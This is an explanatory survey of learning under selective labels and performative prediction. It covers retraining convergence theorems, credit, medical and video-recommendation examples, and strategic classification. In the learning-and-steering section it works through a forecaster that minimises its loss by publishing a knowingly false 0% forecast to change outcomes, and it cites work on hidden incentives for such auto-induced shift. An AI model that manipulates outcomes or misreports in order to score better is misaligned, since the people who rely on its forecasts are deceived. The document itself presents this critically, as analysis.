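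Some researchers use expert judgment in place of missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds labels for cases on which experts consistently agree. This helps if they agree because of their expertise, but if they share a prejudice, the model learns it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose potential for neurological recovery went unobserved because of a treatment decision. It uses experts' guesses to evaluate models on these patients and keeps these patients separate from those with known outcomes.

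### Learning from logged decisions

Many systems record an outcome for every action they take, but not what the alternatives would have produced. A help desk that sends a ticket to the billing team learns whether that was the right team. If it wasn't, the log does not show which team was. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

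In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) studied small language models that choose one option from a list. The logging system followed the starting model 90% of the time and picked an option uniformly at random the other 10%, so every option could appear in the log. One method trained only on logged choices that were right. The other trained on all logged choices and minimised (r − p)², where p is the model's probability for the chosen option and r is 1 if that option was right and 0 otherwise.

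Keeping the failures helped, as it had with Composer's broken tool calls. On Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the second method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate after 5,000 logged choices, and 1.5 points below a model trained with every correct answer. It was also more reliable when confident. Its answers with at least 95% probability were correct 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for training on successes alone, although it gave fewer such answers. Yuan simulated the feedback from known answers, and several comparisons used a single training run.

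Importance weights made no difference in this experiment. For any option in the log, the squared error is lowest when p equals the true chance that the option is right, however often the logging system chose it. A flexible enough model can therefore learn these chances without weights. This argument does not cover options the system never chooses, which is why the random 10% matters.

### Retraining against the worst case

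Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to retrain under a hard threshold, when the lender has no lottery and its model also changes the applicants. For an approved applicant, their method uses the ordinary loss. For a rejected one, let α be the unknown repayment probability and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the model's losses if the applicant would repay or default. The expected loss is

ℓ₀ + α·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

This is linear in α, so if the lender knows that α lies between l and u, the expected loss is largest at l or u. The method trains on a smooth upper bound of that worst case.

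The limits l and u come from approved applicants who resemble the rejected one. Suppose the repayment probability can change by at most L = 0.15 per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If an approved applicant one unit away has a repayment probability of 60%, the rejected applicant's is between 45% and 75%. Other approved applicants nearby can narrow the range.

The researchers prove that the method ends up within κ/(1 − η) of the performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Here κ is the largest gap that the missing labels can cause in one update, and η, which must be below 1, is the factor by which full-label retraining shrinks the distance between any two models. With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, for example, the final distance is at most 0.2. The models might keep moving within that distance, since the theorem does not show that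 they settle.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants per round for 400 rounds, starting from US credit scores. After each round, scores rose for applicants whose repayment probability was above 50% and fell for the others. These changes were larger for applicants the model had rated highly. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%, and its training objective also penalised differences in average score between Black and white applicants.

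The robust method came closest to the stable model, at a distance of 0.212, and its loss approximately matched that of a lender who could see every outcome. Retraining on approved applicants alone ended farther away. Adding approved applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference, so here too more data of the same kind did not correct the error. But when the model had stronger effects on applicants, a method that fills in missing labels with its own predictions also matched the loss with full labels, despite ending farther from the stable model. Distance from the stable model is therefore an imperfect guide to a lender's loss.

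The lender still has to explore, because L cannot be estimated from applicants above the cutoff alone. Two populations can look identical above the cutoff and differ completely below it. The main experiment assumed that the lender knew L. Estimating L from 2,000 randomly approved applicants instead gave 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The distance from the stable model rose to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001. An expert's cautious upper limit for L could replace the random approvals, but the intervals would be wider.

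### When doctors know more than the model

Doctors who choose which patients to test for heart disease can have information that a predictive model lacks. They confirm a blocked coronary artery by catheterization, an invasive test that they order only for some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An ECG shows some forms of the disease but often doesn't show others.

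In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 100 of them have a disease that the ECG cannot show. Doctors notice alarming symptoms and test 90 of these 100, but only 45 of the 900 healthy patients. The disease rate is therefore 67% among the tested patients and about 1% among the untested. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 400 of them have the disease. Doctors test 90% of this group regardless of symptoms, so the disease rate is 40% among both the tested and the untested. A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG means higher risk than an abnormal one, and would rank the untested patients in the wrong order.

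Importance weighting fails here unless the weights account for what the doctors knew. Schubert and colleagues simulated this situation and measured each model by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.378 on untested patients, and weights based on the ECG signal alone did not change it. Weights that included the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.638, as did training only on the visible form of the disease.

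The real data came from an emergency department with 2,437 catheterized visits and 65,854 untested ones. The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The models' AUROCs on catheterized patients were 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted major adverse cardiac events within 30 days. All three models did worse than chance on these patients, with AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478.

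They then trained models for particular diagnoses on a Chinese dataset of 18,909 catheterized patients and applied them to the emergency department patients. Among untested patients, models for three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the tenth of untested patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had an adverse event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model for all these diagnoses together was little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.517.

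The pattern fits the proposed mechanism, but the study does not isolate it. Adverse events are only a rough substitute for missed disease, and they differ from the outcomes on which the models trained. Among catheterized patients, the unstable-angina model also tended to rank those who had adverse events below those who did not (AUROC 0.402), so the difference between tested and untested patients cannot explain the whole reversal. The study does not report this AUROC for the three models trained on stents and bypasses, so it is unclear how much of their decline came from the change of outcome.

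## If predictions change outcomes, does retraining settle?

Even a lender that sees every outcome has a problem if its predictions change those outcomes. It can retrain on the new data, but deploying the retrained model changes the data again. Repeated retraining may converge on one model, alternate between several, or diverge.

### Can a published forecast come true?

Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could not produce valid economic forecasts, because forecasts influence the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied formally in 1954 with a study of prices, and Herbert Simon did the same that year for elections, in which a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, all three argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for the public's reaction and publish a prediction that then comes true.

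Let R(ŷ) be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, when the forecaster publishes ŷ. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which means the gap g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero.

1. R(0) is at least 0, so g(0) is at least 0.
2. R(1) is at most 1, so g(1) is at most 0.
3. If R is continuous, so is g. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and there the forecast comes true.

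In the bridge example, a 20-minute forecast led to a 30-minute crossing, and a 30-minute forecast led to a 20-minute crossing. If the crossing time varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 20 and 30 minutes is correct. For instance, if the crossing takes 50 minutes minus the forecast, a 25-minute forecast is correct.

The proof gives no method for finding this number. A service that doesn't know how drivers react might forecast yesterday's crossing time. Starting from 20, its forecasts then alternate between 20 and 30 forever. If drivers reacted half as strongly, so that the crossing took 37.5 minutes minus half the forecast, the forecasts would be 20, 27.5, 23.75, 25.6 and so on, approaching 25. If they reacted 1.2 times as strongly, the forecasts would be 20, 31, 17.8, 33.6 and so on, further from 25 each day. A forecast of 25 would come true in all three cases, but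 the service's forecasts approach 25 only when the reaction is weak.

### The distribution map and stability

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) carried this question over to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In this setting, a model makes a separate prediction for each person, it may be too simple to predict perfectly, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes. The distribution map D(θ) covers all of this by giving the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying model θ. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the map has no memory, so the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first.

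To express how strongly a model affects the data, the theory needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance W, also called the earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work that turns one pile into the other: the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If one borrower in ten raises a credit score by 5 points and nobody else changes, the distance is 0.5 points. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and φ,

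W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε·‖θ − φ‖.

Similar models must therefore produce similar data, and ε = 0 is the textbook case in which the model has no effect.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS minimises E[loss(θ; z)] over θ, for z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Suppose a lender codes homeowners as x = 1 and renters as x = −1, and predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 0.5 + θx. Applicants with higher predictions get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay, so the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and θ approaches 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the lender predicts that 75% of homeowners will repay, and 75% do, though only 70% would have if the lender had made the same prediction for everyone.

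An operator can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to current data and seeing whether it changes. But the current data don't show what data other models would have produced, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A stable model may not be performatively optimal, because a different model might have a lower loss on the data that model would produce.

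### When retraining converges

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues concerns repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the exact best fit to the distribution that its predecessor produced. It uses two properties of the loss:

- **Strong convexity, γ**, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat there, a slight change in the data can move the best model a long way. A large γ holds it in place.
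- **Smoothness, β**, measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A small β means that shifted data pull the model only gently in a new direction.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, which means that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold, while with a factor of 0.99 the same reduction can take nearly 690 rounds.

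For the squared loss (θ − y)² on a single number, the slope 2(θ − y) changes by 2 for each unit of θ or y. So γ and β are both 2, and the condition is ε < 1. This matches the bridge example, where the forecasts settled when the drivers' reaction had strength 0.5 but not 1 or 1.2.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the best fit to D(θ) and G(φ) the best fit to D(φ). With many parameters, the slope of the loss is a vector called the gradient. The version below assumes that each best fit lies in the interior of the set of allowed models, so the average gradient is zero at each best fit.

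1. Under D(θ), the average gradient is zero at G(θ). By strong convexity it grows with distance, so at G(φ) its length is at least γ·‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖.
2. Under D(φ), the average gradient at G(φ) is zero. The gradient in step 1 therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two distributions.
3. Moving one data point by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. Turning D(φ) into D(θ) thus changes the average gradient by at most β·W(D(θ), D(φ)), which is at most βε·‖θ − φ‖.
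4. Combining these bounds gives γ·‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ εβ·‖θ − φ‖, and therefore ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)·‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. Setting φ = θ_PS in step 4 gives the stated rate, because retraining leaves θ_PS unchanged.

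### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any one condition is missing.

Without strong convexity, even a tiny effect can prevent convergence. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ, with ε > 0. If the first θ is positive, so is the outcome, and retraining minimizes the loss by choosing θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next retraining chooses θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable.

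A loss that isn't smooth causes similar swings. The loss in the paper's example has a kink, a point where the slope changes abruptly, so a moderate change in the data can move the best fit to the other side of the kink. Retraining then alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). In this example, the swings get larger as ε, the strength of the predictions' effect on the data, gets smaller.

When predictions affect outcomes too strongly, retraining can fail to settle. With squared loss and y = 1 + εθ, each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, this adds 1 to θ every round, and no stable model exists. When ε is above 1, a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

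Finally, the response may be discontinuous, so that no finite ε describes it. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No prediction then matches the outcome it causes, so no stable model exists, and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

These are worst cases, so a system that violates the condition may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people. In the simulation, people altered three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. With the penalty used, γ/β was at most 0.027, and only the smallest ε tried, 0.01, met the condition. Retraining settled within a few rounds at small values of ε and diverged at large ones. In a later version of this simulation, described below, it settled even at ε = 25.

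A better algorithm cannot remove the threshold in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above it, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

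### Mixing models

In the alternating example, the predictions approach 1/2 if the learner trains on all past data instead of only the latest. Starting from a prediction of 0, the next models predict 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. No single model is stable, since a prediction of exactly 1/2 always produces the outcome 0. But if the operator picks one of these models at random for each case, about half the picks are exactly 1/2 and produce 0, and most of the rest are just below 1/2 and produce 1. No fixed prediction does better than 1/2 on such data, so the mixture is approximately stable.

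In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that this works for any distribution map, continuous or not. Some regret bounds in online learning hold even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the loss, so they also cover a population that reacts to the deployed model. If a learner's regret over T rounds is at most B, a model picked at random from its T models has an expected loss at most B/T above that of the best fixed model on the same data. For squared loss with numbers between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data gives a gap of at most (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. This guarantee has the same weakness as ordinary regret, because it compares models on data that the mixture itself produced.

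It can also take many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm for convex losses that needs roughly d·log(1/gap) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. This is far fewer for a credit model with ten parameters, but it doesn't help for a neural network with billions. If the conditions of the 2020 theorem hold, the average of the models in the resulting mixture is a stable model, even exactly at the threshold.

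### Deploying often or rarely

Repeated risk minimisation assumes unlimited data between deployments. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) studies learners that receive one case at a time and must decide when to release an updated model. In greedy deployment, the learner releases the model after every update. In lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data collected under the deployed model before releasing the next one.

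Greedy and lazy deployment both converge when ε < γ/β, but they need different numbers of deployments and cases. With greedy deployment, the average squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. If a lazy learner collects a number of cases proportional to k^a before its next deployment, the squared distance falls in proportion to 1/k^a. Ignoring constants, a greedy learner needs 10,000 deployments and 10,000 cases to reach a squared distance of 0.0001, while a lazy learner with a = 2 needs 100 deployments and on the order of a million cases.

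In the paper's experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model had weak effects, and lazy deployment when it had strong ones. There is also good reason to use lazy deployment when deploying a model is much harder than collecting data. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

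Reusing older data is another way to reduce the number of deployments. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier models converges for a broader class of problems and can be faster. The bridge illustrates why. Forecasting yesterday's time makes the times alternate endlessly between 20 and 30. Forecasting the average of the last two days instead gives times of 20, 30, 25, 22.5, 26.25 and 25.6, and the swings die out. Averaging helps here because successive errors have opposite signs. It would not stop errors that all have the same sign and keep growing.

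### Populations that respond gradually

Borrowers don't rearrange their finances on the day a bank changes its model, and some hear of the change later than others. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The transition map Tr has joint sensitivity ε if its output changes by at most ε times the sum of the change in the old distribution and the change in the model. If ε is below 1 and the operator keeps one model in place, the population eventually settles into a distribution specific to that model. A model and its settled distribution form a stable pair if the model is the best fit to that distribution.

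Retraining in every round converges to such a pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

which is stricter than the condition without memory. For squared loss, where β = γ, the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.6θ. Retraining then settles at 2.5. With memory, let the outcome be 1 + 0.6d + 0.6θ, where d is the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 1.2θ, and the models run away.

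Waiting for the population to settle before each retraining doesn't help in this example. With θ held fixed, the outcome settles at (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4 = 2.5 + 1.5θ. Each retraining would then multiply the difference between successive models by 1.5 instead of 1.2.

When retraining converges, waiting between retrainings can reduce the number needed. Brown and colleagues adapted the lending simulation to three groups of applicants. One responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. The bank either retrained in every round or waited three rounds, until all groups were responding to the current model. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, waiting required fewer retrainings but more rounds. Accuracy rose well before the models stopped changing, so a bank that cares mainly about accuracy may not need full convergence.

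The delay also created an inequality between otherwise identical groups. Over the first ten rounds with ε = 25, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The difference disappeared as the models settled.

### Strong feedback and stable signals

Weak influence is a poor description of a video service, where placement may affect watch time more than quality does. In July 2026 Moritz Hardt published a result for such cases. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that if the service deploys the predictor f, the average outcome for a case with features x is

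αf*(x) + βf(x).

Here f* is the stable signal, a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The positive number α is the strength of the signal, and β is the strength of the feedback. This β is not the smoothness constant of the 2020 theorem. Deployment may also change how often each kind of case occurs, as long as every kind still occurs.

The service retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty δ·f(x)² on large predictions. The calculation takes three steps.

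1. For a given x, let m be the average outcome under the current model. The best new prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa², so a = m/(1 + δ).
2. Substituting for m gives the update fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).
3. This update leaves f_δ = αf*/(1 + δ − β) unchanged. Each round multiplies the difference from f_δ by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every start exactly when |β| < 1 + δ.

The table follows a single video with α = 1 and f* = 1, starting from a prediction of 0.

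| Retrainings | β = 0.5, no penalty | β = 1.2, no penalty | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 | 2.98 |
| Limit | 2 | None | 3.33 |

With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the prediction still has a stable point at −5, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. Retraining from 0 never reaches it, and the service would not want it to, because the stable predictions rank videos in the wrong order. A video with a signal of 2 gets −10, while a worse video with a signal of 1 gets −5. With the penalty, the predictions settle at 6.67 and 3.33, which ranks the better video first.

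Retraining therefore recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. At the penalised limit, the service predicts 3.33 for the video with signal 1, but the average outcome is 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5. In general, the settled prediction is 1/(1 + δ) of the true average. A service can ignore this error if it only ranks videos, but not if it sells advertising based on predicted watch time.

The service can also use two updates to measure the feedback. In the last column of the table, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.667 and then to 1.2. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and this ratio equals β/(1 + δ), so β = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The update rule then gives the signal's contribution, αf* = 1.5 × 0.667 − 1.2 × 0 = 1. The service can calculate the unpenalised stable point from β and αf* without further retraining. It cannot separate α from f*, because only their product affects the data. With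 real data it should measure early, since later changes are small and sampling noise could obscure their ratio.

For a single prediction, Hardt's threshold already follows from the 2020 theorem. The penalty raises the strong convexity constant from 2 to 2(1 + δ) and leaves the smoothness at 2, so the theorem also requires the feedback strength to be below 1 + δ. Hardt adds an account of where retraining ends up and lets the mix of cases change arbitrarily. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that increasing a penalty to force convergence may eliminate meaningful equilibria. In the example, the penalty does replace −5 with 3.33, but 3.33 is better for ranking videos.

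That conclusion depends on β being the same for all videos. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.2, while video B has a signal of 1.5 but feedback of 0.3, because prominent display helps it less. With δ = 0.5, A settles at 3.33 and B at 1.25, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. Hardt's theory covers such differences, and the service could still recover each video's signal from two updates, but it would have to correct the ranking itself. If the signal or the feedback changes over time, the two-update method needs further assumptions.

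A service that needs only a ranking can rescale its predictor to a fixed size after each round instead of adding a penalty. With equal, positive feedback for all videos, the predictor's direction converges to the signal's however strong the feedback is, unless the first predictor points exactly the opposite way. If φ is the angle between the predictor and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β). With 10% signal and 90% feedback, an initial angle of 90° falls to about 11° within 22 rounds. Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train partly on their own output.

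### How far real systems meet the conditions

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops*, Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", mainly because people often act on a cutoff. In Wisconsin schools, for example, students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff are much more likely to graduate than the prediction alone would suggest, and the likelihood jumps at the cutoff. Doctors who treat everyone above a certain predicted risk create the same kind of jump.

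However, a jump for each student doesn't always mean a jump for the population. If students' scores are spread out, a slight change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the overall distribution changes slightly. The distribution changes abruptly when many students have nearly the same score. Cutoffs therefore make a large ε likely, but they don't by themselves rule out a finite one.

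The conditions on the loss are easier to meet for simple models than for neural networks. An operator can make the loss of a logistic regression strongly convex by adding a penalty. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore assumes that the data distribution depends on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This is more realistic, since a borrower responds to a lender's decision and not to the model's weights.

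Nobody can estimate ε from an ordinary log. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly. Hardt's two-update method can measure sensitivity, but only if the response has the assumed linear form and nothing else changes between deployments. For example, if a recession happened between two updates of a credit model, the method would count its effects as effects of the model's predictions.

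The theorems also assume that the operator sees the outcome of every case. With selective labels, retraining can settle on a bad model even when predictions affect no one, so when a model stops changing, that is weak evidence that it is right.

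## Can a learner allow for its own influence?

Retraining responds to changes that a model has already caused. A learner could instead work out in advance how each candidate model would change the data, and choose between the candidates on that basis. Its goal is then the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest risk after deployment:

θ_PO minimises PR(θ) = E[loss(θ; z)] over θ, for z drawn from D(θ).

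PR(θ) is the performative risk. Unlike a test for stability, it judges every model on the data that the model itself would produce.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on a distribution D, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

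The first term is the loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss caused by changing the data, and reducing it is steering.

Suppose an event has probability 0.2 + 0.4θ when a forecaster publishes the forecast θ, and the loss is squared error. The stable forecast solves θ = 0.2 + 0.4θ, so it is 1/3. The event then happens a third of the time, and the risk is 0.222. For any forecast, the performative risk is

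PR(θ) = (0.2 + 0.4θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.8 − 0.4θ)θ² = 0.2 + 0.2θ².

The optimal forecast is therefore 0, with a risk of 0.2. On the current data, its risk would be 0.333, compared with 0.222 for the forecast of 1/3. But publishing a forecast of 0 cuts the event's probability from 33% to 20%, which lowers the risk by 0.133, more than the 0.111 added by the worse fit.

This forecast is dishonest, since the forecaster announces that the event cannot happen while knowing that it will happen 20% of the time. Lower risk also doesn't mean that anyone benefits. A forecast of 0 prevents some defaults if the event is a loan default, but it keeps some students from graduating if the event is a student's graduation. Squared error is equally low in both cases, because predictable outcomes lower it whether or not they are good.

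A prediction can also be useful because it leads someone to prevent the predicted event. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a collision alarm, whose predictions turn out wrong whenever the driver brakes in time. An operator who cares about the outcome has to include it in the loss function.

### Searching for the optimum

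Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to certify a model as optimal, an operator has to compare it with every other model on the data that each would produce. The simplest way to search is to try small changes. A forecaster starting from 1/3 could publish 0.283 in some cases and 0.383 in others. The expected losses are 0.216 and 0.229, so the forecast should go down. This difference reaches twice its standard error after about 1,200 cases under each version. A model with many parameters needs many such trials, and all of them are run on real people.

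Small steps can also miss the forecast with the lowest risk. If the event's probability is 0.2 + 0.7θ, where θ is the forecast, the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.3θ − 0.4θ². Starting from a forecast of 0.3, each small improvement lowers the forecast until it reaches 0, where the risk is 0.2. A forecast of 1 would have a risk of only 0.1. Small steps miss it even though the loss is strongly convex and the probability is linear in the forecast.

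To avoid such traps, the operator has to try models that are far apart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that reduces the number of trials. It borrows from bandit algorithms, which learn about options by trying them, but it gets more out of each trial. After deploying θₜ, the operator has the resulting data and can calculate how any other model θ′ would have scored on them. Only the effect of the changed data remains uncertain. If the distribution map has sensitivity ε, and the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, then

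|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θₜ))| ≤ Lε·‖θ′ − θₜ‖.

In the first example, ε is 0.4 and L is 1. On the data from the forecast of 1/3, a forecast of 1 would have a risk of 0.667, so its performative risk is at least 0.667 − 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.4. The forecast of 1/3 has a performative risk of only 0.222, so the forecaster can rule out a forecast of 1 without trying it. The forecaster can rule out every forecast above 0.733 in the same way. For a forecast of 0, the lower bound on performative risk is 0.2, which is below 0.222, so the forecaster still has to test it.

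The cost of the whole search is its performative regret,

Σ [PR(θₜ) − PR(θ_PO)].

Like policy regret, this compares the learner with what would have happened under the alternative. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's regret over T deployments is of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2))·(Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

where d is at most the number of parameters. Once the second term dominates, halving the average regret takes eight times as many deployments if d is 1, and 4,096 times as many if d is 10. The operator also needs a trustworthy upper limit on ε.

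A learner needs much less data if it assumes a form for the response. A forecaster who assumes a straight line can publish 0.2 and 0.6, observe that the event happens 28% and 44% of the time, and calculate that the optimal forecast is 0 without publishing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Lin and Zrnic that the excess risk of this approach has two parts. One is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other comes from assuming the wrong form, and more data do not reduce it. A rough model of the response can therefore beat a bandit search when data are scarce. But if people stop believing the forecaster when it announces 0%, the straight line is wrong at 0, the forecast that the calculation recommends.

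### What past predictions can reveal

An operator may already have records it can use to learn the response. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when this is possible. They assume that a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the person's features, a setting that later work calls outcome performativity. Their method trains a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the earlier prediction. The operator can then enter the prediction a new model would make and see what outcome to expect.

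A learner has difficulty estimating its own influence because the features usually determine the prediction completely. Suppose the true outcome is y = x + 0.5ŷ, where x is the feature and ŷ the prediction, and the deployed model always predicted ŷ = 2x. Every record then has y = 2x. The true formula fits these records perfectly, but so do y = 2x, in which predictions have no effect, and y = ŷ, in which only predictions have an effect. If a new model predicts 0 for everyone, the three formulas give outcomes of x, 2x and 0. More records of the same kind cannot show which formula is right.

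Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the records can be enough in three situations:

- The predictions contained some randomness, such as noise that the operator added to protect privacy. The records then cover any prediction that had some chance of occurring for a person with those features.
- The deployed model was more complex than the direct effect of the features. If that effect is a straight line and the model predicted 2x + x², any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
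- The predictions took only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". If everything else varies smoothly, a jump in outcomes at the cutoff shows what the prediction did.

The second and third situations also require the effects of the features and of the prediction to be additive. All three require the operator to have stored the predictions, which many datasets omit.

The researchers tested the method on US census data with simulated responses to income predictions. When the past predictions came from a deterministic linear model, adding them as an input made the forecasts for a new model less accurate. In the three favourable situations, adding them reduced the error to that of a model trained on data from the new deployment. Because the simulated responses had the form the method assumes, the test gives little evidence of how often real responses do. The researchers recommend using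 the method for gradual updates that stay close to the old model. They also note that regulation would make it hard for a lender to assign interest rates at random.

### When people change their features at a cost

Strategic classification derives the response from people's incentives. The operator announces a model, and each person then chooses which features to present. Someone with original features x presents the x′ that maximises

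f_θ(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f_θ(x′) is the value of the resulting prediction to that person and c is the cost of the change.

Suppose a loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and raising a credit score costs $10 a point without making repayment any likelier. The lender wants to approve everyone whose original score is at least 600. If it sets the cutoff at 600, applicants with original scores of 550 and above will get loans. A lender that allows for this sets the cutoff at 650 and approves exactly the people it wanted. But a good borrower with a score of 620 now has to spend $300 to reach the cutoff, and would have spent nothing if it were 600.

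Researchers call this cost to deserving applicants the social burden. The usual assumptions are that everyone is fully informed and perfectly rational. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a finding by Jagadeesan and colleagues that, within a broad class of alternatives, these assumptions lead to the optimal rules with the greatest social burden. The conclusions are also fragile, because stable models can cease to exist if even a small share of people do not act strategically. In the example, the cutoff of 650 would reject good borrowers who had never heard of the rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people respond imperfectly, and it gives less conservative optimal rules.

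### Forecasts that come true on average

A forecaster can also aim for calibration instead of the lowest risk. Forecasts are calibrated if an event happens 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other value. Multicalibration also requires this within many groups of people. The proofs of the 1950s showed only that a correct public forecast exists when the reaction to it is continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that under outcome performativity a forecaster can always find multicalibrated predictions efficiently, even if the reaction has jumps.

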